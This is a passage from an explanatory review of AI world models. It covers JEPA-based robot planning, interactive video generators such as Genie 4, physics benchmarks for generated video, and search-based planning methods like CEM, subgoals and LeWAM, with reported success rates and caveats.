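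The paper reports a strong correlation between lower error and better robot performance. In simulation, abilities appeared in a sensible order as compute increased: reaching a position emerged at around 10²⁰ operations, moving a held object emerged at 3 × 10²⁰, and getting around an obstacle improved sharply at about 10²¹. However, the relation depended on how the models were trained. With two-step rollouts, performance on the obstacle task improved only erratically with compute, and a 300-million-parameter model beat one with a billion parameters. The clear trend appeared after training with ten-step rollouts.

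Pushing an object took the most compute. No model succeeded below about 10²² operations, and only the 2-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter models exceeded that budget. The arm started in its goal position, so only the object's location distinguished the start from the goal, and a model that ignored the object had no basis for moving the arm. The standard for success was generous, since the object only had to move toward its target.

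On the real arm, success rates were as follows:

| Parameters | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 30% | 2% | 17% |
| 50 million | 30% | 8% | 13% |
| 100 million | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| 300 million | 37% | 18% | 17% |
| 1 billion | 50% | 24% | 10% |
| 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% |
| 4 billion | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% |

Averaged over the three tasks, success rises from 16% to 48%. Individual results are less reliable because the paper reports 30 trials for each, though the lifting task probably had more, since 30 trials cannot produce a rate of 2%. In pick and place, the differences among the three largest models could easily be due to chance. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident, while larger ones recovered better from a bad approach. For comparison, π0.5, a policy that maps images and a written instruction directly to actions,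 succeeded 53% of the time on pick and place, 5% on grasping and never on lifting. RoboJEPA received a goal picture instead of text, so these results don't show which method is better.

With V-JEPA 2 as the encoder, the predictor often collapsed beyond a certain size, even though the encoder was frozen. Using V-JEPA 2.1 instead solved this. The two encoders are about equally good at classifying videos. V-JEPA 2.1 scores lower on a test of intuitive physics (58.8% against 66.0%) but is much better at estimating depth and outlining objects. Zholus and colleagues suspect that a robot's world model benefits more from detailed information about where things are than from features associated with physical understanding. The encoders also differ in size and training, so this remains a hypothesis.

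### When little of the picture moves

The Gaussian constraint prevents total collapse, but an encoder can satisfy it and still lose the information needed for acting. Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, showed this with a simulated game in which a disc has to push one of several small objects into a coloured zone. LeWorldModel, which succeeds 98% of the time at pushing a large T-shaped block, succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials of this game.

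Random actions changed 0.64% of the picture per predicted step with the T-shaped block and 0.37% in the new game, where the disc seldom hit anything. An encoder could therefore ignore the disc and the objects with very little loss of accuracy, and satisfy the Gaussian constraint with variation in anything else. Probes confirmed this. Their best estimate of the disc's position from the latent state was off by 163 pixels in a 512-pixel frame, about the same as always guessing the average position. Different actions led to almost identical predictions, so the model failed the test of sensitivity to intervention.

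Adding an inverse dynamics loss raised success from 0.3% to 35%. Strohm and colleagues applied the loss both to pairs of encoded states and to pairs of a current and a predicted state. Using only the encoded pairs gave 30% success, while using only the pairs with a predicted state gave 1%. The gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the actions so that they no longer matched the images, which shows that it came from information about actions rather than from the extra network. A frozen general-purpose image encoder reached 5%, or 16% with the added loss, so freezing the encoder is not sufficient either.

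In another test, Strohm and colleagues changed the game but kept the training method the same. Doubling the size of the objects didn't help, because they still rarely moved. Making the objects lighter and the disc larger and faster raised the share of the picture that changed to 1.65%, and the unrepaired model then succeeded 53% of the time. This is good evidence that the model had failed because its actions changed too little of the picture.

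Much of the 35% comes from scenes where the disc only has to move to a zone, which the repaired model solves 99% of the time. When the disc has to steer an object, the model succeeds 16% of the time, and it never succeeds on the hardest scenes. The repair also did not improve planning with larger encoders. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) tries a variant that recovers the action from the difference between two latent states. Where measured positions are available, using them as Liu and colleagues do would address the missing objects more directly.

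These results qualify LeCun's argument. Latent prediction can discard details an agent needs, such as a small cup in a wide view of a kitchen, along with those it doesn't. Another part of the training has to signal that the cup matters.

### LeCun's position and the generative reply

LeCun has since left Meta and is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which IBM says has raised 1.03 billion dollars and is building world models for industrial and other physical uses. He still opposes the generative approach. IBM quotes him as saying that a generative model meant to predict every detail of the future "will fail". In slides for an April lecture, LeCun (2026) writes that token-based generative models "simply do not work" with high-dimensional, continuous, noisy data. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports that he considers large language models useful but not a route to real intelligence.

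Builders of generative models can answer that a model can learn the range of possible futures and produce one of them, without having to predict which curl of steam will appear. Suppose a cup tips left 60% of the time and right 40%. A video generator can show it falling left in some samples and right in others. RoboJEPA outputs a single state, and the best single answer under its loss is the median, which here means a cup that always falls left. The missing 40% may be what matters for planning. *VJEPA* (2026) raises this objection to standard JEPAs and replaces the single prediction with a probability distribution over latent states. Current generators are therefore good at representing several futures, but a model can do this without predicting pixels.

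Pixel targets also cannot collapse. *Rethinking JEPA* therefore first trains an encoder to reconstruct hidden pixels, then freezes it and trains a second network to predict the frozen encoder's latent states. The second network outperformed V-JEPA 2's encoders at equal compute, even when the first encoder was small and mediocre. Reconstruction can thus supply useful targets, although the better network still learned by predicting latent states.

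World Labs' Atlas is harder to reconcile with LeCun's prediction of failure, since it generates a minute of coherent video and estimates 3D geometry well. His view is more plausible for planning, where a robot must compare thousands of possible futures before each move and does not need images of them. RoboJEPA needs several seconds per plan even without generating images. But Zholus and colleagues did not run the same search with a pixel-predicting model trained on the same robot data, so we cannot tell from their success rates how much the abstract representation contributed.

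## Generating the next images of an interactive world

RoboJEPA plans without generating images of the future, but a person exploring a simulated kitchen needs such images, as does an agent that takes camera images as input. A video generator can produce them, though an ordinary one turns a written description into a finished clip that the viewer can't influence. A video generator is a world model in the stricter sense only if each new image depends on what the user or agent has just done.

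### From noise to a frame

A colour frame of 1280 × 720 pixels contains about 2.8 million numbers, so video generators compress it first. A typical encoder shrinks the picture eightfold in each direction and keeps 16 numbers at each position, which leaves 160 × 90 × 16 = 230,400 numbers, a twelfth of the original. A decoder turns these numbers back into a picture, so the encoder, unlike a JEPA's, has to keep enough detail to redraw the steam and the glint on the cup. Many encoders also merge four consecutive frames into one set of numbers. This saves computation, but at 24 frames a second the model can respond to a key press only every sixth of a second.

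The generator itself usually works by *diffusion*. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, count 63 diffusion models among 163 papers that present a system, more than of any other type. In one common version, training takes a real compressed frame z, mixes it with random noise ε, and asks a network v to work out the difference between the two:

- z_τ = (1 − τ) z + τ ε
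- loss = ‖v(z_τ, τ, c) − (ε − z)‖²

The number τ sets the share of noise, from 0 (a clean frame) to 1 (pure noise). The variable c is the other information given to the network, such as earlier frames and the action. To generate a frame, the system starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the network's output until τ reaches 0.

The cup that tips left 60% of the time and right 40% shows how this procedure settles on one of several possible futures. If the frame is reduced to one number, −1 for left and +1 for right, the network's best estimate of z from pure noise is the average, −0.2, which would look like a blur of two cups. If the partly cleaned number is 0.4 halfway through, the probability that the cup is falling right rises to about 0.77, and the best estimate moves to 0.54. The remaining steps will then probably produce a clean picture of a cup falling right.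 Over many runs with fresh noise, about 60% end with the cup on its left side.

### A new frame for every action

An ordinary video generator removes the noise from all the frames of a clip together, and lets early frames draw on later ones. The end of the clip therefore takes shape along with its beginning, and an action halfway through would come too late. An interactive model has to generate in order, sampling each frame from

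p(z_{t+1} | z₀, …, z_t, a₀, …, a_t)

The next frame can depend only on the compressed frames and the actions so far. The model then adds the new frame to the history, and the user acts again.

Generating frames fast enough is difficult. At 24 frames a second, the system has 42 milliseconds for each frame. If removing the noise takes 50 passes through a large network, each pass must take less than a millisecond. Developers therefore train a second network to produce the first one's result in a handful of passes. Wang and colleagues list this process, called distillation, among the advances that made interactive models possible.

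The other problem is that errors accumulate. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, note that this generally makes frame-by-frame generation harder than generating an entire video. If each frame were 0.1% brighter than the last, nobody would notice the change between frames, but after a minute the kitchen would be about four times as bright. As with RoboJEPA, training the model on its own earlier outputs helps it correct such drift.

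### Actions that nobody recorded

The model also needs examples of actions and their results, but most video has no record of which buttons anyone pressed. Google DeepMind's first Genie, from early 2024, inferred the actions instead. Its developers trained it on 30,000 hours of unlabeled internet footage from hundreds of two-dimensional platform games.

During training, one network received the past frames and the next frame, and had to summarize the change between them by choosing one of eight codes. A second network received the past frames and the code, and had to reconstruct the next frame. Eight codes amount to only three bits, far too few to describe a picture. The best use of them is to convey whatever the past frames leave open and matters most to the next picture, which in a platform game is often whether the character runs, jumps or stands still. The codes are called *latent actions*.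 At playing time the developers discarded the first network and let the user choose the code directly. (This Genie filled in missing image tokens instead of removing noise, but the same idea works with diffusion.)

The inverse dynamics loss of the previous section also involves inferring an action from two states, but with the true action available as a target. Here nothing ties a code to a deliberate act, so if an enemy moves whenever the player does, the code may cover both movements. In a handheld video of somebody opening a drawer, the shaking of the camera changes every pixel while the hand changes only a few, so the codes may well describe the shaking. Platform games suit the method because the player's choices cause much of the change on the screen. The developers also obtained consistent codes from videos of a robot arm, although with a more limited range of scenes.

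### Genie 4

Later versions accept ordinary controls. Genie 2, which Google DeepMind (2024) introduced in December 2024, turned one image into a three-dimensional world that a person or an AI agent could explore with keyboard and mouse. Genie 3 followed in August 2025 and was the first in the series to respond in real time. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced the current version, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026. Google opened it to subscribers of its most expensive plan on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) and to developers a day later.

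| | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 720p | 720p |
| Sound | None | Ambient noise, music and speech |
| Continuous interaction | A few minutes | Around a minute |
| Changes by typed text | Weather, new objects and characters | The same, plus camera, sound and sequences of events |
| Language model guiding events | No | Yes |

The resolution for Genie 4 comes from Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026), and the session length from Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*. By Google's own figures, Genie 4 runs for less time than Genie 3. However, 凤凰网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites The Verge for a maximum of two minutes, twice the length of Genie 3's public version. That comparison uses the 60-second limit that Google had set for the public, not how long Genie 3 could run. Google has since raised the limit for Genie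 3 to three minutes, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026).

One improvement is that a single network predicts sound and picture together, according to the research engineer Hang Qi in an interview quoted by 凤凰网, so a footstep and its crunch can come from the same prediction. Google also uses language models to direct the action. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, monitors the incoming frames, plans the next steps and checks whether they have happened. 凤凰网 gives the example of a stove that catches fire, after which smoke should appear, the sprinklers should start and the people should react. Language models can help with such a sequence because they have learned from many descriptions of similar events, whereas a generator that works frame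 by frame easily loses track of it.

This division of labour makes it harder to tell what the video generator has learned. If the sprinklers come on because Gemini wrote that they should, the knowledge that fires set off sprinklers comes from Gemini. Google DeepMind's robotics demonstration has the same problem. Gemini 4 Argon writes a multi-step plan, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it renders the robot carrying them out. A caption such as "the gripper lifts the cup" already includes the outcome. A robot would need to predict whether its grip will hold, but a generator that follows the caption will show it holding.

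Events that a user types in also differ from an agent's own actions. Parker-Holder and Fruchter acknowledged that in Genie 3, text could make it rain or bring in a new character, but the agent did not necessarily do these things itself, and it could perform only a narrow range of actions directly. An agent benefits from practising in sudden rain, but it still needs to learn what its own actions can do.

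### Turning away and back

Suppose the user looks at the cup beside the drawer, turns to the window, and turns back. A conventional game engine keeps the cup's position in a table whether or not the cup is on the screen. A frame-by-frame generator has only its earlier frames. If the frames with the cup are still within its context, attention can copy the cup from them. Otherwise, the model will generate something that suits a kitchen, perhaps another cup or a kettle.

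A long context takes a lot of computation because the model has to use the history again for every new frame. With the encoder described above and patches of 2 × 2 positions, a frame gives 3,600 tokens, and a minute of video gives 5.2 million, or 1.3 million if the encoder merges every four frames into one. Developers can keep only recent frames, compress older ones, or retrieve those that show where the camera is now pointing.

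Oasis, a playable late-2024 imitation of the game Minecraft, had too short a context to keep its world consistent. Willison observed in *Genie 2* that looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground was enough to make Oasis generate a completely new world. Genie 2 could restore at least some of what had left the view, and Genie 3's visual memory reached back about a minute. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call this consistency emergent, meaning that they built no map into the model.

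Google DeepMind still warns on its Genie 4 page that details and objects can drift, especially in longer sessions, after several complicated edits, or when the user moves around. Popular AI collected viewers' reports of examples in the launch videos: a second castle appears as the camera moves, a tower changes from square to round within about eleven seconds, and a motorcyclist gains a helmet although the prompt specified none. Nobody has counted how often this happens, and the videos can't be used to calculate a rate because Google selected and shortened them.

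Builders can instead store the scene explicitly in 3D, as a mesh or as the Gaussian splats that Atlas can produce. The representation itself then keeps the geometry fixed. According to *Game Worlds on Tap*, a 3D mesh is more cumbersome to make but gives developers more control. Parker-Holder and Fruchter counter that worlds generated frame by frame are far more dynamic. A compromise is to store a rough 3D version of the scene, project it into the current view, and use a video generator to repair the gaps and errors. *Hybrid 4D World Model* describes the system 4World as working this way.

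An agent needs a world that keeps changing off screen, which neither stored frames nor a fixed 3D store quite provides. If the kitchen tap is running when the user turns away, the sink should be fuller twenty seconds later. A model that stores the earlier frames perfectly may still restore the old water level, and so may one that uses a 3D scan. A generator has to learn to update what is off screen from videos in which the camera returns to something that has changed, and such videos are fairly rare.

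### Testing the physics

A generated video can be consistent even if the objects in it move incorrectly. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang and colleagues tested motion in a fully controlled simulation. They trained diffusion models on up to three million simulated videos of balls that moved at constant speed, collided, or flew in an arc. Each model received the first few frames of a video and generated the rest. The researchers then measured the balls' velocities in the generated frames and compared them with the simulator's.

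For sizes and speeds within the training range, the errors were tiny and shrank further with bigger models and more data. Outside that range, the errors were about ten times as large, and neither bigger models nor more data closed the gap. After training only on fast balls, a model tended to speed up slow ones. If the training videos included fast balls moving in both directions, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction partway. This reversal makes sense if the model, rather than applying the law of uniform motion, imitates the most similar training video and occasionally picks one in which the ball goes the other way. The models also gave colour priority over shape, so an object could change into the shape that its colour had been paired with in training.

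The models handled new combinations of familiar elements better. Kang and colleagues built each scene from four of eight kinds of object and kept some combinations back for testing. When they raised the number of combinations in training from 6 to 60, the share of test videos that people judged physically abnormal fell from 67% to 10%. This result may be more relevant than the one on unfamiliar speeds for a model trained on a large part of the internet's video, because such a model will meet many new combinations but few speeds outside its training range. A robot that handles an unusually heavy pan, however, is working outside that range.

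The Physics-IQ benchmark of Motamed and colleagues (2025) uses real events instead. The researchers filmed 66 scenarios, such as objects colliding or falling, twice each from three angles. Because two real takes never match exactly, a score of 100% means that a generated video differs from a real one no more than the two takes differ from each other. The best of the first models tested scored below 30%. Sora's videos were the hardest to tell from real footage, yet Sora scored near the bottom, so visual realism was a poor guide to physical accuracy. A few months later, Sand AI reported that its model Magi-1 scored 56% when given the opening seconds of the real video.

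Those systems are old, and their scores should not be used to judge Genie 4, but Google has not published a comparable measurement of the new model. Popular AI points out that the launch examples include no reproducible comparison with measured trajectories, and that one convincing clip of a bursting watermelon does not establish that mass and momentum behave properly across hundreds of variations.

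Wang and colleagues made the broadest assessment, comparing 200 works, up to June 2026, against eight capabilities of conventional simulators. These include physics, control, stability and *state feedback* (access to facts such as an object's position or mass while the simulation runs). They conclude that world models can already replace simulators for interaction and control in particular settings, but still fall critically short on guaranteeing that physical laws hold, providing state feedback, and running long simulations reproducibly. Only 17% of the works had physics as a principal contribution, compared with 62.5% for control. These percentages measure what researchers worked on, not how well they succeeded, and the 200 works exclude Genie 2 and 3, which Google released without formal papers.

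### "What if I push it?"

Chu and colleagues describe an intensifying debate over whether large generative models are "merely plausible generators or genuine world simulators". Parker-Holder and Fruchter credit Google's video models with a deep understanding of intuitive physics. A decent argument for this view is that training a network to predict what follows from thousands of different actions strongly favors learning how things work. Wang and colleagues argue instead that current models are "conditional-distribution samplers rather than physical-evolution solvers", which learn the visual patterns in their data and not invariant laws.

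That contrast is less decisive than it sounds, because the transition function P(s′ | s, a) is itself a conditional distribution, and Wang and colleagues define a world model as such a distribution. A sampler that had learned the right distribution would be a simulator. To do so, it must learn how outcomes depend on the action, including actions that rarely occur in the videos.

Consider a cup ten centimetres tall with a base six centimetres wide. The robot arm pushes it slowly from the side at height h. If μ is the friction coefficient between cup and table, the cup tips over before it slides when

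μh > 3 cm

With μ = 0.5, the critical height is six centimetres. A push at four centimetres slides the cup along the table, and a push at eight knocks it over. People in videos mostly push cups low down because they rarely want to spill anything, so a model could learn that pushed cups always slide. It would then generate a sliding cup even for a push at eight centimetres, with the right reflections, a steady shape and a suitable scraping sound.

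This video would be correct on a smoother table. With μ = 0.3, the critical height is ten centimetres and the cup does slide. Only someone who knows this table or pushes the cup can see the error. When the friction is unknown, a good model should generate some futures in which the cup slides and others in which it falls, and the proportion should change as the gripper moves up.

An evaluator can test for this by generating many futures from the same frame at both heights and comparing them with real pushes. This is awkward to do with Genie 4, because users control it with a keyboard, a mouse and written prompts, none of which specifies a height in centimetres or a force. The result is also awkward to measure. A physics engine can report the cup's angle directly, but most video models return only pictures, so a second system has to judge from them whether the cup fell. Wang and colleagues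 audited 163 papers and could confirm only six whose models let a user query the state of objects or physical parameters while running.

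## Planning by searching through predicted futures

A world model predicts the effects of actions, but a planner still has to choose which to take. The most direct way is to try many action sequences in the model and carry out the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. RoboJEPA and most other planners that use a JEPA work this way.

### The loop

Suppose the robot arm receives a picture of the cup standing to the left of the chest, clear of the drawer. It then repeats five steps:

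1. Encode the current camera image and the goal picture as latent states.
2. Sample many candidate sequences of actions.
3. Roll the model forward through each sequence.
4. Score each sequence by the distance between its last predicted state and the goal state, and sample new candidates near the best ones.
5. Execute the first action or the first few, take a new image, and start again.

With f as the encoder, g as the predictor and d as a measure of distance, the search looks for

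a* = argmin d(ẑ_H, z_goal)

where

- ẑ₀ = f(o_now) and z_goal = f(o_goal)
- ẑ_{k+1} = g(ẑ_k, a_k)

H is the horizon, the number of steps the model looks ahead. The score depends only on the last predicted state, so a plan that bumps the chest on the way gets no extra penalty if the final state matches the picture.

This is *model-predictive control* because the system executes only the start of each plan before searching again. Each new search starts from a new image instead of the model's prediction, so it uses the cup's actual position. The loop can therefore tolerate a biased model fairly well. In one test by Assran and colleagues, the movement with the best score was about 5 centimetres long when the correct one was 10. An arm that always covered half the remaining distance would still get close to the target, with 5, then 2.5, then 1.25 centimetres left.

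The usual search is the *cross-entropy method* (CEM). Suppose a block has to move 10 centimetres to the right along a line, a plan consists of two pushes, and the model predicts that the block moves exactly as far as each push. CEM starts with a bell curve for each push, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 4 centimetres, and draws six plans:

| Plan | First push (cm) | Second push (cm) | Predicted position (cm) | Distance to goal (cm) |
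|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 2 | −1 | 11 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| D | −2 | −4 | −6 | 16 |
| E | 4 | −1 | 3 | 7 |
| F | 3 | 5 | 8 | 2 |

It keeps the best three, B, C and F. Their first pushes average 3 centimetres and their second pushes 4, so the new curves are centred on these values, with standard deviations of about 1.6 and 1.4. The central plan now takes the block to 7 centimetres instead of 0. The next round might draw pushes of 4.5 and 5, which leave the block half a centimetre short of the target. After a few more rounds, the curves are narrow and centred close to a solution. The arm then makes only the first push. If the block slips and moves 4 centimetres instead of 5, the next search has 6 centimetres to cover.

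### V-JEPA 2-AC

Assran and colleagues tested this loop on real robots with V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of V-JEPA 2 that takes actions as input. They trained its predictor on four-second clips from Droid, a public collection of recordings of people remotely operating a Franka arm. They calculated the actions from the arm's recorded positions. The training data included failed attempts, but no labels for what the person was trying to do or whether the attempt succeeded.

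The test robots were Franka arms in two laboratories, each with one ordinary camera. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned Octo, a policy that also accepts goal pictures, to imitate the Droid recordings. These are the success rates averaged over the laboratories, with ten trials per task in each:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
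| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a held cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move a held box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The scores are rough, since pick and place scores higher than grasping alone even though it requires a grasp. Pick and place also had extra help. Besides a picture of the final goal, the researchers supplied one of the object in the gripper and another of it near its destination. The robot switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps, so the researchers, rather than the search, determined that grasping came first. They also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked, because the model has to infer from the image which way the arm's "left" and "forward" point.

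Researchers in one laboratory ran the same kind of search with Cosmos, a video generator they had fine-tuned on Droid. Cosmos took about 4 minutes to choose each action. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds while comparing ten times as many candidates, which made it about 150 times as fast per candidate. Cosmos reached target positions 80% of the time but never completed a pick-and-place task, while V-JEPA 2-AC completed 80% of these tasks with the cup and 50% with the box.

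The difference in success is hard to interpret because Cosmos had so few candidates to choose from. The difference in speed matters more, and faster generators only partly reduce it. V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated 8,000 candidates per action. A real-time generator that takes 42 milliseconds per frame would need over five minutes to generate one frame for each candidate, unless it ran many in parallel.

### Errors that compound

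The tasks above take a few movements each. Over longer distances this kind of planning deteriorates quickly, and one cause is that the model's errors feed into its later predictions. If an error starts at 1% and grows by a tenth with each step, then after n steps it is

eₙ = 1% × 1.1ⁿ

which gives 2.6% after 10 steps and 117% after 50. A more accurate model helps less than one might expect. Halving the initial error delays any given level of error by only about seven steps, because 1.1⁷ is nearly 2. Slowing the growth helps far more, which is why developers train models on their own rollouts.

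Predicting in fewer, longer steps also helps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) compared a model that needs up to 16 steps to predict two seconds of robot motion with one that needs a single step. The single-step model was less accurate up to about one second ahead but more accurate beyond about one and a half seconds.

Replanning limits the effect of prediction errors, but a planner still relies on the model's predictions as far as its horizon. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) found that longer horizons lowered success when planning with LeWorldModel, a small model of 15 million parameters that represents each image as 192 numbers. The test was PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block. Each goal was an image from a recording, taken a fixed number of steps after the start. When the goal was 50 steps away,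 looking 25 steps ahead gave 52.7% success and looking all 50 steps ahead gave 22.0%. When it was 75 steps away, horizons of 25, 50 and 75 steps gave 18.0%, 10.7% and 3.3%.

Besides compounding error, the larger search space is probably another reason. Each push on PushT consists of two numbers, so a 25-step plan has 50 numbers to choose and a 75-step plan has 150. The number of possible plans multiplies with every added step, but the number of candidates stayed the same, so the random sample covered a smaller share of the possible plans.

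### Distances that mislead

A short horizon can also make planning fail, even when the predictions are accurate. Suppose a robot is two metres from its goal, with a wall halfway between them, and the only doorway is three metres to the side. A robot standing in the doorway is √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2 metres from the goal, further than when it started. If the horizon ends there, the planner will prefer standing still, because that leaves the robot closer to the goal. A horizon long enough to include the other side of the doorway would solve this, but it would require longer rollouts, which have larger errors.

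Robot arms often have to make such detours. To move a cup to the right, an arm that starts to the right of the cup must first move left to reach it.

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) separated this problem from prediction error. The paper studied LeWorldModel on a task much like the example, in which a dot has to pass through a doorway into another room. For every position of the dot, it measured the straight-line distance between the dot's latent state and the goal's. Near the goal, shorter distances meant shorter routes. Farther away this no longer held, and some positions had a smaller latent distance to the goal than all the positions around them. In every failed trial, the dot got stuck in a region far from the goal.

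The researchers then replaced the learned predictor with the simulator itself, which carried out every candidate plan and returned the exact result. They also tried another measure of distance. They linked each encoded training image only to close neighbours and measured the shortest chain of links from the predicted state to the goal, much as one measures a journey by road. This required no retraining. The table gives success rates over 100 trials:

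| Task and steps to goal | Straight line, learned predictor | Straight line, exact predictor | Chain of links, learned predictor | Chain of links, exact predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, 75 | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
| Moving a cube, 100 | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| PushT, 50 | 43% | 58% | 61% | 84% |
| PushT, 100 | 14% | 13% | 28% | 36% |

In the two rooms, perfect prediction did not help as long as the distance was wrong. With the cube, correcting either the prediction or the distance helped, and correcting both helped most, so the two are separate causes of failure. More search did not make up for these errors, since quadrupling the number of candidates raised success with the straight-line distance by at most 3.2 percentage points on any task at its longest range.

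On PushT at 100 steps, almost two thirds of the trials failed even with exact predictions and the better distance measure. You et al. suspect that contact is the cause. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube cannot lift it, yet its latent state may be almost the same as that of a gripper holding the cube. Their links also run in both directions, although a robot can push a block into a corner and then be unable to push it out. All their starts and goals came from recordings used in training, so the method was not tested in unfamiliar places.

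### Subgoals

Planners can divide long tasks into parts, as people do. Zhang and colleagues train two models that share the same latent states. The fine model predicts the effect of single actions, and the coarse model predicts the effect of *macro-actions*. Each macro-action is a short list of numbers into which another network compresses a sequence of actions. The planner first uses the coarse model to search for macro-actions that lead to the goal. It then takes the first state predicted along the way as a subgoal and uses the fine model to search for actions that reach it.

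The method removed the need for pictures of the intermediate stages. Given a single picture of the goal, V-JEPA 2-AC never succeeded at pick and place. Adding the coarse model raised its success rate to 70% with a cup and 60% with a box, over 50 trials each. Success at opening and closing drawers rose from 30% to 70%. Without subgoals, the planner had managed only the drawers that needed a straight push or pull. On PushT at 75 steps, with DINO-WM as the fine-scale model, success rose from 17% to 61%.

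Caselli and colleagues tried to transfer the idea to LeWorldModel and at first made it worse. Their system, Hi-LeWM, keeps LeWorldModel frozen and adds 12.5 million trainable parameters. An encoder compresses up to 15 actions into a macro-action of 32 numbers, and a coarse predictor learns to jump between randomly chosen moments of a recording. They compared three ways of reaching PushT goals 50 steps away:

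| Source of subgoals | Success |
|---|---|
| Coarse model | 38.7% |
| None (ordinary planning) | 52.7% |
| True future states from the recording | 73.3% |

The last row shows that the low-level planner can follow good subgoals, so the problem was the coarse model's proposals. The researchers traced the poor proposals to the search. When they fed the coarse model macro-actions from a recording, its predictions missed the true states by 0.081 after one jump and 0.216 after two. With macro-actions selected by CEM, the errors were 0.347 and 0.011. The search had found macro-actions that seemed to end almost exactly at the goal but passed through an intermediate state that was useless as a subgoal.

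This resembles the Doom agent that learned to put out fireballs inside its model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes the general problem that a planner optimizing inside a learned model tends to find the model's errors. Here, CEM could pick any 32 numbers as a macro-action, including combinations that no real movement would produce.

Caselli and colleagues therefore restricted the search to macro-actions close to those in the training data. Success at 50 steps rose to 48.7%, and to 64.0% when the planner chose all its subgoals at the start and kept to them. At 75 steps, the restricted search did better when it kept revising its subgoals, succeeding 32.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% when the subgoals were fixed and 18.0% for ordinary planning. These figures are probably somewhat high, because the researchers reported the best of several settings for each method. Zhang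 and colleagues had also used the training data to limit their search. This and their larger model may partly explain their better results.

*FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) drops the high-level search. It trains a network to predict which latent state usually comes next, using videos of people or programs completing a task, without any record of the actions. It then uses a frozen world model to search for actions that lead to the predicted state. Because the network imitates successful runs instead of optimizing a score, no high-level search can exploit its errors. The method beat planners with and without subgoals on distant goals. It also needs only an instruction instead of a goal picture. However, it works only for tasks with demonstrations, and the instructions came from a fixed list of 10 for a robot arm and 20 for a walking robot.

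### LeWAM

CEM starts from random actions, and few random actions do anything useful to an object. In a simulated task called Transport, two arms have to pass an object between them. Each action consists of 14 numbers, so a 25-step plan consists of 350. LeWorldModel with CEM succeeded 2.8% of the time, about as often as random movement (2.7%). If none of the sampled plans touches the object in the right way, CEM can't use their scores to find better plans.

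*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026), introduced in October, replaces the random start with a learned one. A single network of 17 million parameters learns to predict both the next latent state and the actions that the recordings contain in a given situation. Both tasks train the same encoder, under LeWorldModel's Gaussian constraint. Like the diffusion models that generate video, the action predictor turns noise into a plausible sequence of actions, so different noise yields different proposals.

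To plan, LeWAM proposes actions, predicts the state that follows the first five, proposes more actions from there, and continues until the plan is long enough. It builds several plans this way in parallel. Then, five times, it calculates how a small change to each action would alter the predicted distance to the goal and adjusts all the actions to reduce that distance. A penalty discourages large departures from the original proposals, which should make it harder to exploit the model's errors. The robot executes the first five actions of the best plan, and then LeWAM plans again.

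The main comparison is between LeWAM and LeWorldModel using CEM. LeWAM did better on all ten tasks at the standard distance, with an average success rate of 93.5% against 50.9%. It averaged 89.7% against 28.6% on tasks with a lot of contact, and 46.2% against 10.9% on four tasks with goals 100 steps away. Other baselines included DINO-WM and a policy that imitates recordings without planning. On a puzzle that requires pressing linked buttons in the right order, that policy reached 44.0% and LeWAM 80.7%.

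The averages conceal large differences between the four long-range tasks:

| Task | LeWorldModel, 25 steps | LeWAM, 25 steps | LeWorldModel, 100 steps | LeWAM, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 68.7% | 94.7% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Moving a cube | 100% | 100% | 4.0% | 82.0% |
| Cube, drawer, window and buttons | 44.7% | 82.7% | 36.0% | 56.0% |
| Button puzzle | 10.0% | 74.0% | 0.7% | 3.3% |

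LeWAM also planned 32.3 times faster on these tasks, making 52.5 plans a second compared with LeWorldModel's 1.62. LeWorldModel evaluated 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds, whereas LeWAM needs far fewer because its proposals are already reasonable. On PushT, sampling more than eight proposals brought no consistent benefit.

Most of the gain seems to come from those proposals rather than from better prediction. When Fu and colleagues had LeWAM act on its proposals directly, without any search, it succeeded 86.7% of the time on the four tasks with nearby goals. Search raised this to 91.5%, with most of the improvement on PushT. When they removed the action predictor and ran CEM on LeWAM's predictions alone, it did worse than LeWorldModel on PushT (84.0% against 92.4%) but better on the cube task (86.0% against 63.8%). The comparison with direct action covers only nearby goals, so it is unclear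 how much search contributes at 100 steps.

On a real arm, LeWAM ran without planning. It averaged 33.3% over three tasks, between two established policies at 28.9% and 38.9%, so its planning results are so far confined to simulation. (Confusingly, *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) describes a different model with the same name. It plans by searching over the noise from which the actions start, and the paper acknowledges that this is slow.)

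### How far planning reaches

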